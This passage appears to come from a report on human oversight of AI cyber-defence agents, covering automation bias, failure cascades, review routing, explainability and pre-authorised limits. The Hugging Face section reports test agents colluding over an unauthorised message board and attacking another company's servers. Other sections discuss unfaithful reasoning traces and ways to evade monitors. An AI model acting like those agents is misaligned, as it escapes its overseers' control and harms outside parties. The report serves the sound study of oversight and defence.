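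The survey and Bono's trial are compatible, because an agent can shorten the work on each email and still give analysts the new task of deciding whether the agent is right. The agent may also change which work is left for analysts. Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, sorted 29 functions of a security operations centre by the attention they need and judged that most of the valuable ones need a great deal. They did not measure anyone's workload. But if they are right, automating the easy work would leave analysts with fewer decisions and less relief between the hard ones. Anyone who automates routine cases, as Geer and Hermann propose, would have to allow for this when deciding how many of the remaining cases one person can handle.

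### Whether expertise and training help

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

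Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The model accounts for practice scores, which matters because cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to how often the public changed theirs.

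This is encouraging for those who want to train people to use AI well, but the experiment did not assign anyone to training. Cadets differ from other young adults in many ways, and they took part three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The experiment also tested only errors of commission.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and infer that whatever keeps cadets from trusting AI too much does not stop them from trusting it too little. The figure probably overstates distrust. They say the analysis covers cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, which should be about half the trials with AI advice. But 236 cadets judging five aircraft each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials with advice, and the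 analysis contains 516. It therefore seems to include people whose first answer was right and who had no reason to change it because the AI agreed.

Parasuraman and Manzey were less hopeful about training. They concluded that both experts and novices become complacent about automation, and that practice alone does not prevent it. The results are compatible, since a cadet who weighs advice well on ten aircraft might still stop checking it after ten thousand.

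Research on how experienced security staff judge alarms is just beginning. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly decided whether an alarm indicated a real problem in 83 per cent of cases, but they could rarely justify their decisions correctly. The 83 per cent needs to be compared with the share of alarms that were harmless, because someone who dismissed every alarm would be right about that share. Still, the employees' difficulty in justifying their decisions suggests that experienced staff may recognise familiar patterns without being able to explain them. Recognising a pattern is quick, which helps with a long queue, but it helps less when an agent proposes something the reviewer has never seen.

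There is even less research on how an AI's stated confidence affects analysts' decisions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes such studies as scant, particularly where missing an attack is much worse than investigating a false alarm. Deciding whether to disconnect the login server is harder still, because wrongly approving and wrongly refusing can both do serious harm.

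## Whether effects across networks can be foreseen

More time, more colleagues and better training will not help the analyst if nobody can predict what disconnecting the login server will do. Failures spread unpredictably through networks long before AI agents ran them, although critics of human approval often blame AI for this problem.

### Two failures that did not need AI

In June 2017, attackers hid malicious code in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military. The malware, known as NotPetya, looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data. It copied itself between machines using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows. It soon spread abroad because foreign companies had linked their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere. The Danish shipping company Maersk told investors that it expected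 to lose $200 million to $300 million. Lohn puts the total damage in the billions and cites the attack as a reason to doubt that cyberattacks will remain more of a nuisance than a disaster.

The attackers behind NotPetya have never said whether they expected the damage it did outside Ukraine. Anyone who reviewed the plan could have predicted that the code would spread beyond the country, because it copied itself to every machine it could reach. The reviewer would have needed a map of Maersk's internal network to predict that it would disrupt the company's ports. A conscientious approver therefore had enough information to refuse, even though she could not have forecast that disruption.

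The second case was a faulty software update rather than an attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a small file meant to help its security software detect new attack techniques. The file made the software read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Only machines online during those 78 minutes could receive it. Microsoft still estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Those were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services, including airlines.

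Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's first published fix involved starting a machine in safe mode and deleting the file. The company withdrew the file little over an hour after releasing it, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the release.

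A human approver would probably have let the file through. It had passed an automated check that had a bug, files of the same type had worked since March, and the type had passed a stress test. Reading this evidence more carefully would not have helped much, because the evidence was wrong. Trying the file on a few hundred machines first would very likely have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike already released full versions of its software in stages, but it sent out these smaller files quickly so that customers could keep up with new threats. It has since promised to release the smaller files in stages too.

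NotPetya spread along connections between machines, whereas CrowdStrike customers' machines crashed separately because they ran the same software. A map of network connections would not have revealed that shared weakness. The crashes also affected people who had no dealings with CrowdStrike, such as airline passengers. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* quotes a Microsoft post saying that the incident showed "the interconnected nature of our broad ecosystem".

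An attack can also do less than forecast. Defenders can disable an attacker's tool with a simple change, and sometimes do so by accident when they install a routine update. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2017 finding by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that nobody can store cyber weapons "with confidence that they will work when needed". When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it attacked Ukrainian communications and energy systems, but the damage was limited and the Ukrainians recovered quickly.

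### How a small error ruins a forecast

A simple model shows why the size of a cascade is hard to predict. Suppose each failed system causes R others to fail on average. One initial failure then leads to an average of R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + ... = 1/(1 − R).

| Estimated R | Expected total failures | Expected total if R is really 0.05 higher |
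|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 20 | No limit |

An analyst who estimates R at 0.9 when it is really 0.95 will expect half as many failures as she should. If R reaches 1, the expected total in the model has no limit, though a real cascade would continue only until people stopped it or no systems were left to fail.

Few organisations could estimate R that precisely. Suppose a company has records of 100 earlier failures, which directly caused 90 more. Its estimate of R is 0.9, with a typical error of nearly 0.1 from chance alone. The true value could easily be 0.8, which gives an expected total of 5 failures, or 1, at which the expected total has no limit.

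The average is also a poor guide to any single cascade. If each failure causes others independently and at random (a Poisson distribution), then at R = 0.9 about 41 per cent of cascades end with the first failure. More than half involve no more than two systems, even though the average is ten. Roughly one in sixty reaches 100 systems or more, and these few raise the average. An analyst who has approved thirty disconnections without trouble may wrongly conclude that they are safe, because she has not yet seen a large cascade.

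In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet, and he misjudged its effects. The program, known as the Morris worm, checked whether each machine already had a copy. Administrators could have stopped it by making their machines always answer yes, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway after one in seven such answers. He underestimated how often the worm would check, and the extra copies crashed computers at universities and military sites.

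The formula treats all systems alike, but systems in real networks differ. Forty services depend on the login server, while a laptop may have none depending on it. The model also starts with a single failure, whereas CrowdStrike's file caused millions at once. It is useful for showing how sensitive a forecast can be, but it can't predict what will happen to the payroll system.

### What AI adds

An AI agent can make an action harder to understand even when the network is simple. Many experimental defensive agents learn by trial and error in a simulated network. An agent loses points when, for example, an attacker takes over a machine or the agent disconnects a service people need. After many simulated attacks, the agent has a policy, a rule for turning what it observes into an action.

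Some training methods also produce a score for each action. The agent might score disconnecting the login server at 0.83 and disabling the stolen account at 0.79. Each score combines the gains and losses the agent has learned to expect, so the analyst cannot tell from 0.83 which services will stop. If the simulation did not include a payroll run, the score does not reflect the harm of interrupting one.

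Staff's knowledge of how an agent behaves may also go out of date. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that developers usually build these agents for a fixed number of inputs and possible actions. An agent trained on one network cannot readily be moved to another of a different size or structure, and adding a new defensive action means changing the agent's design. Developers then have to retrain it, and the new policy may behave differently in situations the old one handled well.

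Agents based on language models can give reasons in words, but a reviewer still has to check whether those reasons are accurate. Reviewers face a different problem when the plan itself is unfamiliar. In 2016, the AI system AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake but that helped it win the game. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect military AI to produce plans like this, and argue that the more creative a plan is, the less a commander will understand it at first. The commander must then either act on a plan she doesn't understand or reject one that might have won.

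Both players in Go can see the whole board, so the experts had no missing information and were confused only by AlphaGo's plan. But that plan was easier to trust than a cyber agent's would be, because AlphaGo had practised the same game it was going to play, under rules that never changed, and the result showed who was right. If a cyber agent proposes disconnecting a print server that looks healthy, it may have detected something people missed, or it may have learned a trick that works only in the simulator it trained in.

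Hill and Blair suggest having several independently developed AIs analyse the same problem. A recommendation would reach the commander only if they agreed, and people would investigate disagreements. This method is better at exposing one AI's errors than at discovering facts that all of them lack. If three AIs are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in a thousand cases. But if all three rely on the company's inventory, which omits nine services, they may agree on a disconnection that stops those services.

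Using AI widely can also create new connections between organisations. Thapa and colleagues warn that failures can spread through shared AI models and synchronised automation, by routes that a model of physical infrastructure does not include. For example, ten hospitals with separate networks might use the same AI model for defence. If that model misclassifies an ordinary software update as an attack, all ten could isolate their machines on the same morning.

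Lohn adds that AI may write software using obscure components that a human developer would never have come across, which would give systems more hidden dependencies. He also thinks AI could reduce them, because systems with a capable model on board might need fewer network connections, or none, and a failure could not reach them as easily.

### The Hugging Face incident

Many agents together can be harder to predict than one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep separate. Some found a way to communicate, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members from the research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised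 message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board. One agent later sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. METR concludes that the agents achieved some things together that none could have achieved alone. Testing a single agent would therefore have given too low an estimate of what the group could do. Testing every combination is impossible in practice, since 1,200 agents form about 719,000 pairs and many more groups of three or more.

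The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of their 17,600 actions failed, but even the failures gave defenders more to read. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that such agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, but at first nobody had any reason to link this to the intrusion. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed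 that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion.

An organisation that needs a week to recognise what its agents have done is unlikely to predict accurately what they will do. Still, Axios reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, so the incident was not entirely unforeseeable. It is also weak evidence about human approval, because nobody was approving the agents' actions one by one. A reviewer shown a single request to contact Hugging Face's servers might have refused it without knowing what 700 agents were planning.

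METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also left out a small part of the activity. For both reasons, their numbers are estimates. Even afterward, people needed AI to understand what the agents under investigation had done.

Human reactions would have been even harder to predict. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. The technical damage would have been the same, but Schneier says this "would be an international crisis".

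### Flash crashes and flash wars

Writers who worry about interacting agents often point to the stock market. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. American regulators traced the fall partly to a program that a fund was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts. It set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds.

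The programs involved had mostly followed their designers' instructions. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems start or escalate in a similar way before people can intervene. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, apply the idea to cyberspace. They also warn that a defensive AI might overreact to something harmless and set off a chain of failures. They rely heavily on material from technology companies and accept that fully autonomous cyber warfare between AIs does not yet exist.

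A company could create a similar loop inside its own network. Suppose one agent isolates any machine with unusually heavy traffic, and another keeps services running by moving them off isolated machines. When the first agent isolates a machine, the second moves its services to other machines. Traffic on those machines rises, so the first agent isolates them too. Each agent would pass a test on its own because the loop occurs only when both are running.

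Cyberspace is more dangerous than the stock market in some respects. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, and after the 2010 crash the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. An organisation can build automatic stops into its own systems, but nobody can pause every network involved in an international conflict, and nobody can undo a data theft or a missed hospital appointment.

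The flash crash is a good model for two agents reacting to each other in a loop, but it also exaggerates how easily an attack would spread or start a war. Traders in a market all respond to the same prices, so a sudden fall reaches all of them at once. Networks differ, so an attack that works against one may fail against another. A war also requires governments to act, and they decide far more slowly than software does. A sudden exchange between automated systems could do serious damage without starting a war, unless governments had also let software decide whether to retaliate.

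### How much of the problem comes from AI

To separate the effects of AI from older difficulties, suppose an experienced engineer, rather than an AI, proposes disconnecting the login server and honestly tells the analyst everything he knows. This removes some of her uncertainty, and AI did not cause the uncertainty that remains.

| Source of uncertainty | Does it remain with the engineer? | What AI changes |
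|---|---|---|
| Services missing from the inventory | Yes | AI can search for them, but AI-written code may add more |
| The same software on many machines | Yes | Organisations may also share an AI model |
| Opponents and defenders who react | Yes | More of them react automatically and quickly |
| No reason given for the action | No, because she can ask him | A policy learned by trial and error does not contain reasons in words |
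| A plan nobody recognises | Sometimes | AI may find such plans more often |
| Unplanned cooperation | Yes, among people | Over a thousand agents can organise within days |

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure came from the first three sources, and neither would have been easy to forecast even without AI in the decision. Critics are right that an approver often cannot foresee an action's effects, but even a perfect explanation from the agent would solve only part of the problem.

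AI makes the old difficulties matter more when it increases the number of actions. Lohn observes that attackers who are unsure whether one attempt will work can make many, which raises both the chance of at least one success and the chance of unintended damage. For example, if each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and a 2 per cent chance of harming a bystander, ten independent attempts have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success and an 18 per cent chance of harming at least one bystander. An approver who judged the attempts one at a time might find the risk of each acceptable.

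### What people can predict

Some cyber operations go as planned. Bahrami and colleagues cite the American operation in Venezuela, during which Caracas briefly lost power as US forces arrived. They describe it as predictable and well timed, but caution that one success does not show it could be repeated. The United States was also far more capable than its opponent. Bahrami and colleagues, several of whom work for companies that sell AI security products, believe that AI can overcome the human limits that have made cyber operations slow and unreliable. The Venezuelan operation shows that planners can sometimes control an effect, but not that AI will make control easier.

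Attackers can make effects more predictable by limiting what a tool does, even if they cannot limit where it spreads. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, infected many computers outside Iran, but most suffered little harm because its destructive part was designed for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. NotPetya had no comparable restriction and damaged whatever it reached.

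A narrowly targeted tool can still be hard to review. Wilson and Donnelly describe DeepLocker, a demonstration by IBM researchers in which a neural network keeps the harmful part of a program encrypted until it recognises the intended target, for example by face or voice. Someone who examined the program beforehand would struggle to discover whom it was meant for, so an approver would have to trust the designer's description.

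Defenders can map the dependencies in their own networks. The company could record every connection to its login server for a month and would probably find most of the nine missing services. A tax program that logs in once a quarter would have only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in that record. The record would also miss a backup system that connects only when something else has failed, which is when the analyst would need to know about it. Lohn thinks AI could help by reviewing all the software in an organisation's supply chain.

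A rehearsal can reveal dependencies that a map leaves out. Staff could disconnect a replica of the server and see which services fail, but a replica built from the inventory will lack the same nine services. Disconnecting the real server for five minutes on a quiet Sunday would be a better test. But people who had already logged in might keep working until their sessions expired, so a five-minute test could miss failures that a five-hour outage would cause. Someone also has to check the results through a route that does not depend on the server, or the test will have the closed feedback that Annett and Giordano describe.

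Attackers have a harder time rehearsing than defenders. They can build a copy of what they know about a foreign network, but switching off parts of the real one as a test would alert its owner. People who approve defensive actions should therefore usually have better forecasts than people who approve attacks, at least for machines their own organisation controls. Defenders rarely have this advantage for the outside services their networks rely on.

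A company can also change its network so that forecasts don't need to be as accurate. Thapa and colleagues recommend containing the spread of failures and limiting what AI systems can do, as well as mapping dependencies. In the cascade model, dividing a network into separate parts might lower R from 0.9 to 0.5. The expected total would fall from ten failures to two, and an error of 0.05 in R would hardly change it. The company could also install a second login server that takes over when staff disconnect the first. The analyst could then approve the disconnection without knowing about all forty services, if the second server works and the intruder has not reached it. But if both servers run the same security software, one faulty update could still crash both.

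## Making machine output reviewable

A company that cannot rebuild its network can still change what its software shows the analyst. It can keep her as the reviewer while sending her fewer AI decisions or making each one easier to judge.

### Fitting the queue to the reviewer

The usual way to shorten the queue is to sort it by risk. Software sends the doubtful or dangerous cases to a person and handles the rest, relying mainly on the AI's confidence to tell them apart. Conklin and colleagues object that this assumes the reviewer has the same capacity at every hour. Their hypothetical submarine technician, who monitors nearly a thousand network nodes, would get as many notifications in a crowded strait as on a quiet passage.

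Conklin and colleagues propose an "oversight engine" that also estimates how busy a submarine's crew is, using data the submarine already records. Other researchers have estimated workload from heart rates and eye movements with better than 90 per cent accuracy in the laboratory, but a crew on watch cannot reasonably wear the sensors. Their rules rate the workload as high if, for example, a torpedo is in the water, the submarine is at periscope depth, the crew is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or the submarine has manoeuvred three times in the past hour. Deep water and few nearby vessels point to a low workload.

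The engine separately estimates cyber exposure, the likelihood that the submarine's current outside connections could produce a genuine cyber event. Exposure therefore rises when communications are active.

When the AI investigates an alert, it writes a reasoning trace, a step-by-step justification of its verdict. The engine rates the risk of each trace from signs such as the AI's confidence and the length of the trace. It then picks one of four actions:

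- handle the alert automatically and log it;
- ask the technician to check the single riskiest step;
- ask him to audit the whole trace;
- refer the alert to a cyber team ashore, if the submarine can communicate.

The engine gives the technician the most valuable reviews first. Suppose an audit takes ten minutes and a single-step check takes two. If he has twenty minutes in the next hour, he could do one audit and five checks. If a busier hour leaves him only four minutes, he does two checks and the AI handles whatever it cannot refer ashore.

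Checking single steps can be more efficient than auditing a whole trace. In the ten minutes that one audit takes, a reviewer could check one step in each of five traces. If every trace is equally likely to contain one mistake, the five checks will find more mistakes on average, provided the engine highlights the faulty step more than one time in five. However, the engine may highlight the wrong step exactly when the AI has not detected its error. In a trace about the login server, it might highlight the evidence of a stolen password and pass over an incorrect count of 31 dependent services because the inventory lists the same number.

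### Busy, exposed or both

During a routine communications window, the submarine is more exposed to attack because it is connected to the outside world, but the crew has little else to do. The engine therefore lowers its threshold and sends the technician more alerts. He has time to audit whole traces, which also keeps him in practice.

When the submarine is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, load is high and exposure is low. The engine raises the threshold for low-value alerts, so a notice about printer firmware does not interrupt the operator. The riskiest traces still reach him, each cut down to one highlighted step. One weakness is that the engine rates exposure only by current connections. If malware came aboard in port and starts working at sea, the engine will still rate exposure as low.

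Load and exposure are both high when, for example, the submarine is near the surface in crowded waters with its communications open. The engine then suppresses the alert, interrupts the technician or refers the alert ashore, depending on the alert's importance and whether anyone ashore can be reached. Referral helps because it gives the work to someone who is not also trying to avoid a collision. If the submarine is under orders not to transmit, the technician has to handle the alert himself or leave it to the AI. Conklin and colleagues do not say how important an alert must be to justify interrupting him.

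They argue that the same conditions make the crew busy and cut it off from help. That is true of a submarine in shallow water under radio silence. But a deep submarine is often out of contact too, and their rules rate deep water as low load. The engine would therefore have to track access to help separately from load.

They are also inconsistent about whether the number of alerts should count towards load. In their table of rules, they exclude the volume of non-cyber alerts and warn that an adversary may influence alert volume, but their description of the engine includes "the alert volume itself". If alert volume counts, an intruder could flood the display to raise the load estimate and with it the threshold, and the engine would then hide more alerts from the technician.

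This problem would be worse in a security operations centre. Much of an analyst's work comes from alerts, which an attacker can trigger, whereas the technician is busy because of torpedoes and traffic, which the intruder probably does not control. A company that copied the design would need to measure workload in ways that attackers cannot easily influence, such as by counting the analysts on shift.

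### Guarding against complacency

Nobody has tested the engine. Conklin and colleagues call its rules "candidate operational heuristics", which they still have to calibrate against recorded data and people's actual performance. They also call it a hypothesis that conditions on board predict how well people review, which is their central claim. If those conditions add nothing to what the AI's confidence already shows, the engine will be no better than ordinary sorting by risk.

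The load estimate also describes the whole room, so it could be wrong about a technician who is idle while his colleagues are busy, or a newcomer who struggles on a quiet night. Researchers could check the estimate by planting known mistakes in traces and comparing how many of them people catch per minute in calm and busy conditions.

Even an accurate engine could make people careless. It handles more alerts by itself when the technician is busy, so he may get into the habit of approving whatever it does send him. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and consider two remedies necessary.

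One option is to record every trace the engine handles automatically, so that somebody can later examine the decision to hide it. An auditor might discover that the engine has been dismissing a certain kind of alert for weeks and correct the rule. The record does not undo the harm from alerts already dismissed, and it helps only if somebody has time to read it.

The other is forced review, in which the engine periodically makes the technician review traces it would otherwise have handled alone. This is meant to keep him alert and stop him from assuming that the AI is always right. A random sample may do the opposite when mistakes are rare. If one in a hundred of these traces is wrong, a sample of twenty will contain no mistakes about four times in five, giving him more reason to think that checking is unnecessary. Planting some mistakes in the sample would give him something to find.

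Forced reviews also take time from the reviewer's other work. The engine can reduce the disruption by scheduling them for quiet periods, but only reviews during busy periods would show how he performs under pressure.

### Explaining one decision

Routing does not show the reviewer why the AI reached its verdict. Dotterrer and colleagues describe several ways to explain the decisions of defensive agents that learn by trial and error, but report that nobody has validated any of them in operational defence.

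Feature attribution estimates how much each observation contributed to a decision. A simple version changes one observation at a time and recalculates the agent's score. For example, an agent might score disconnecting the login server at 0.83. If replacing the unusual data transfer with normal traffic lowers the score to 0.60, the transfer mattered a great deal. If removing the failed logins lowers it only to 0.82, they hardly mattered.

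The analyst can now see that the proposal depends on the transfer, and check whether the transfer was a backup job. But the method can mislead her when observations overlap. If two monitoring tools reported the transfer and either report alone would have led to the proposal, removing one at a time doesn't change the proposal, so both appear irrelevant. A program could test every combination instead, but twenty observations have more than a million combinations.

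A more ambitious approach is to build the agent from parts people can read. Dotterrer and colleagues cite work that makes the agent's reward structure interpretable. A readable reward might show that the agent loses ten points for each service it interrupts and gains fifty for expelling an intruder. The analyst would learn what the agent aims for, but not why it expects this disconnection to work. To learn that, she would need an interpretable policy, one whose rules for choosing actions are short enough to read. She might then notice that payroll isn't in any of the rules. But a short set of rules may handle fewer situations than a large neural network.

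Yaich and colleagues propose using an older design called belief-desire-intention, in which an agent keeps separate records of its beliefs, goals and plans. If an agent recorded that 31 services depend on the login server, an analyst who knew of others could see the record and correct it. The proposal is conceptual, and staff in the security operations centre would also need time to supervise and configure the agents, which would be a new task for them.

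Stated confidence takes much less time to read. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats confidence in a system's output as an important part of situational awareness and distinguishes several levels of uncertainty, starting with the data. So an agent could report high confidence that an account is behaving oddly, but uncertainty about whether the logs are complete.

An agent's stated confidence of 90 per cent is useful only if about nine in ten proposals with that rating turn out to be right, and even then it can mislead. Suppose 100 proposals have that rating, 80 about laptops and 20 about servers. If 78 of the laptop proposals and 12 of the server proposals are right, the rating is accurate overall but far too high for servers. An agent may also report high confidence when an attacker has fooled it with forged logs.

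### When fuller explanations backfire

In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024) asked 44 people, most with some IT experience, to set up small simulated networks with an AI teammate, which was really a researcher following a script. Participants connected the cables while the teammate configured the devices. The teammate displayed its commands and explained why it used them in one exercise, but only announced when it started and finished a task in the other.

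People trusted the teammate less when it gave fuller explanations (1.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.96) and considered it less competent (1.67, compared with 1.84). The explanations made no significant difference to how well people felt they understood its actions. For some participants, the teammate asked permission before every action, but this made no significant difference to trust.

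Hauptman and colleagues suggest that too much communication may have caused the lower ratings, but they did not measure overload. Participants may also have had little use for the explanations, since the tasks were simple and only 14 per cent asked for more. All the ratings are near the bottom of the scale, so people hardly trusted either version. Lower trust can be desirable if an agent makes mistakes, because a wary reviewer may catch more of them, but the experiment measured opinions of the teammate and did not test whether people caught its errors.

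They also summarise a 2021 experiment in the game Minecraft that gives more direct evidence of overload. Explanations helped novices perform better, but a complete decision tree overloaded them. More experienced players did not clearly benefit from explanations. Dotterrer and colleagues cite later work by Hauptman, one of their co-authors, which also found that too much explainability can overload people in high-risk settings.

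These results support using short explanations that a reviewer can expand as needed. In follow-up sessions with twelve participants, Hauptman and colleagues found that what people want explained, and when, depends on what the team needs to know. Dotterrer and colleagues add that people tend to miss or disregard explanations that arrive outside the team's normal channels. If analysts work from tickets, the agent should probably put its reasons in the ticket.

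### What a written trace can show

A language model's reasoning trace is text produced by the same kind of numerical operations that produce its answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached the answer, but it may leave out things that influenced it. Training a model mainly to give correct or convincing answers does little to make its trace accurate. The model may settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it, or do part of the work without writing it down.

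Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning trace reflects how it reached its answer by adding a misleading hint to the question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but its trace contains no mention of the hint, the trace has left out something that affected the answer. Researchers can also alter the trace partway through and see whether the answer changes. Conklin and colleagues cite several studies for the view that traces are "frequently unfaithful" to the computation behind them.

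OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning readers can tell less from it about what the model is doing. This is also a problem for the oversight engine, which partly uses features of the reasoning trace to decide what the technician should review.

An unfaithful trace can still help an analyst make a single decision. If it lists two logins to one account from different countries within a minute, she can look up both, and they are evidence of a stolen password whether or not they influenced the agent. But she cannot safely use the trace to predict what the agent will do next, or to confirm that it had no other reason for its proposal.

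Hill and Blair think that commanders will not have time to verify explanations of an AI's most creative plans, and that a plausible but false explanation may give them misplaced confidence. They also cite a 2024 simulation of a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders decided more slowly because they questioned the AI's logic. They propose instead that independently developed AIs check each other's answers, an idea modeled on artillery crews, who fire only when separate calculations of the aim agree.

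This could shorten a review queue. Suppose three AIs judge whether 120 containment requests are sound, and each AI is independently right 90% of the time. They will disagree on about 32 requests, which an analyst could review in under five and a half hours at ten minutes each. But she would learn nothing about why the AIs agreed on the other 88.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Some analysts seem to prefer material they can judge for themselves. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months of real work. The analysts worked for the security company eSentire in Ireland and Canada and used ChatGPT-4, according to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*. They mostly asked for help interpreting what they were looking at. About 31 per cent of queries concerned understanding,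 analysing or writing commands, and 22 per cent concerned writing or editing text.

CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* reports that the analysts preferred evidence and context that helped them make their own decisions. An agent designed this way would show the analyst the two logins, the data transfer and the list of dependent services before it recommended disconnecting the server.

The study shows what analysts asked for, which may differ from what improves their decisions. It covers one company, where the average analyst sent only about seven queries a month. One-off exchanges made up 41 per cent of the conversations, and only some analysts kept using the model regularly. The analysts also chose when to ask, whereas an analyst who must approve an agent's actions has to respond whenever the agent requests approval. Analysts might also leave more judgments to a newer model. CSIRO plans a follow-up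 with two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, based on about fourteen months of research inside a university's security operations centre, offers another reason to present evidence. Analysts there combined formal procedures with local knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. They can apply more of that knowledge when they see the evidence than when they see only a recommendation. For example, an analyst might recognise the address in a suspicious transfer as a laboratory's usual backup service.

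Good presentation might also save time. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites a 2023 study in which a tool combining automatic detection, explanations and a language-model interface reduced investigation time by 37 per cent, but notes that the evaluation was small. However, an agent that selects the evidence can leave out a record that contradicts its proposal, so the analyst still needs a way to search the original logs.

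### Overload, opacity and the trade between them

| Design | Effect on overload | Effect on opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Load-sensitive routing | Reduces it, if the estimates are right | Hides more of the AI's decisions when people are busiest |
| Forced review samples | Add work | Reveal some of the hidden decisions |
| Agreement between several AIs | Reduces the number of cases to review | Gives no reasons for the answers they agree on |
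| Stated confidence | Helps people choose what to read | Shows how sure the AI is, but not why |
| Feature attribution | Adds some reading | Shows which observations mattered |
| Interpretable policy | Adds little reading if the rules are short | Reduces it directly |
| Full reasoning trace | Adds a lot of reading | Reduces it only if the trace is faithful |
| Organised evidence | Can shorten each check | Leaves the AI's reasons unknown, but makes them matter less |

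Routing and agreement between AIs suit a team whose analysts would decide well if they had more time. Both reduce overload by showing people less of what the AI does, so the team has to use samples and records to see some of what it would otherwise miss. Full traces give the reviewer a more detailed account, but it takes longer to read and may be inaccurate. Interpretable policies and organised evidence are the most promising ways to reduce opacity because they need not lengthen the queue much, but nobody has shown that interpretable policies work in operational defence.

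Organised evidence would probably help the analyst most in deciding whether an intruder is on the login server. She could check a few records quickly without knowing how the agent reached its verdict. She would not learn about the nine missing services from any of these designs unless somebody had already found them.

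## Limiting what machines may do without approval

An analyst working at night may have nobody to ask what disconnecting a server will do. The company can try to settle such questions in advance by having staff, including managers from departments such as payroll, decide which actions the agent may take by itself and record them as pre-authorised limits. People still exercise judgment, but they apply it to rules instead of single actions.

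### Writing a limit

A limit has to be precise enough for software to enforce. "Isolate infected machines" leaves the agent to decide what counts as infected and which machines it may touch. A better limit might let the agent isolate an office workstation if two separate tools report malware on it and it is not on a protected list. The agent could isolate no more than five workstations in ten minutes, would have to notify the analyst each time, and would lose the permission after 30 days unless the head of security renewed it.

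Many security operations centres already use simpler software, which Mohsin and colleagues describe, to run playbooks. These are prepared sequences of steps that start when certain conditions hold. After a phishing report, for instance, a playbook might block the sender's address and revoke the victim's access. Playbooks often fail against attacks their writers did not expect. An AI agent may cope better because it picks its own steps, but its limits must then cover steps that nobody planned.

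The company should enforce the limits outside the agent. If the limits exist only as written instructions to a language model, an intruder who can steer the model may get it to ignore them. A separate program could hold the server passwords and reject any command outside the limits. The agent then could not disconnect the login server, whatever it concluded about the intruder.

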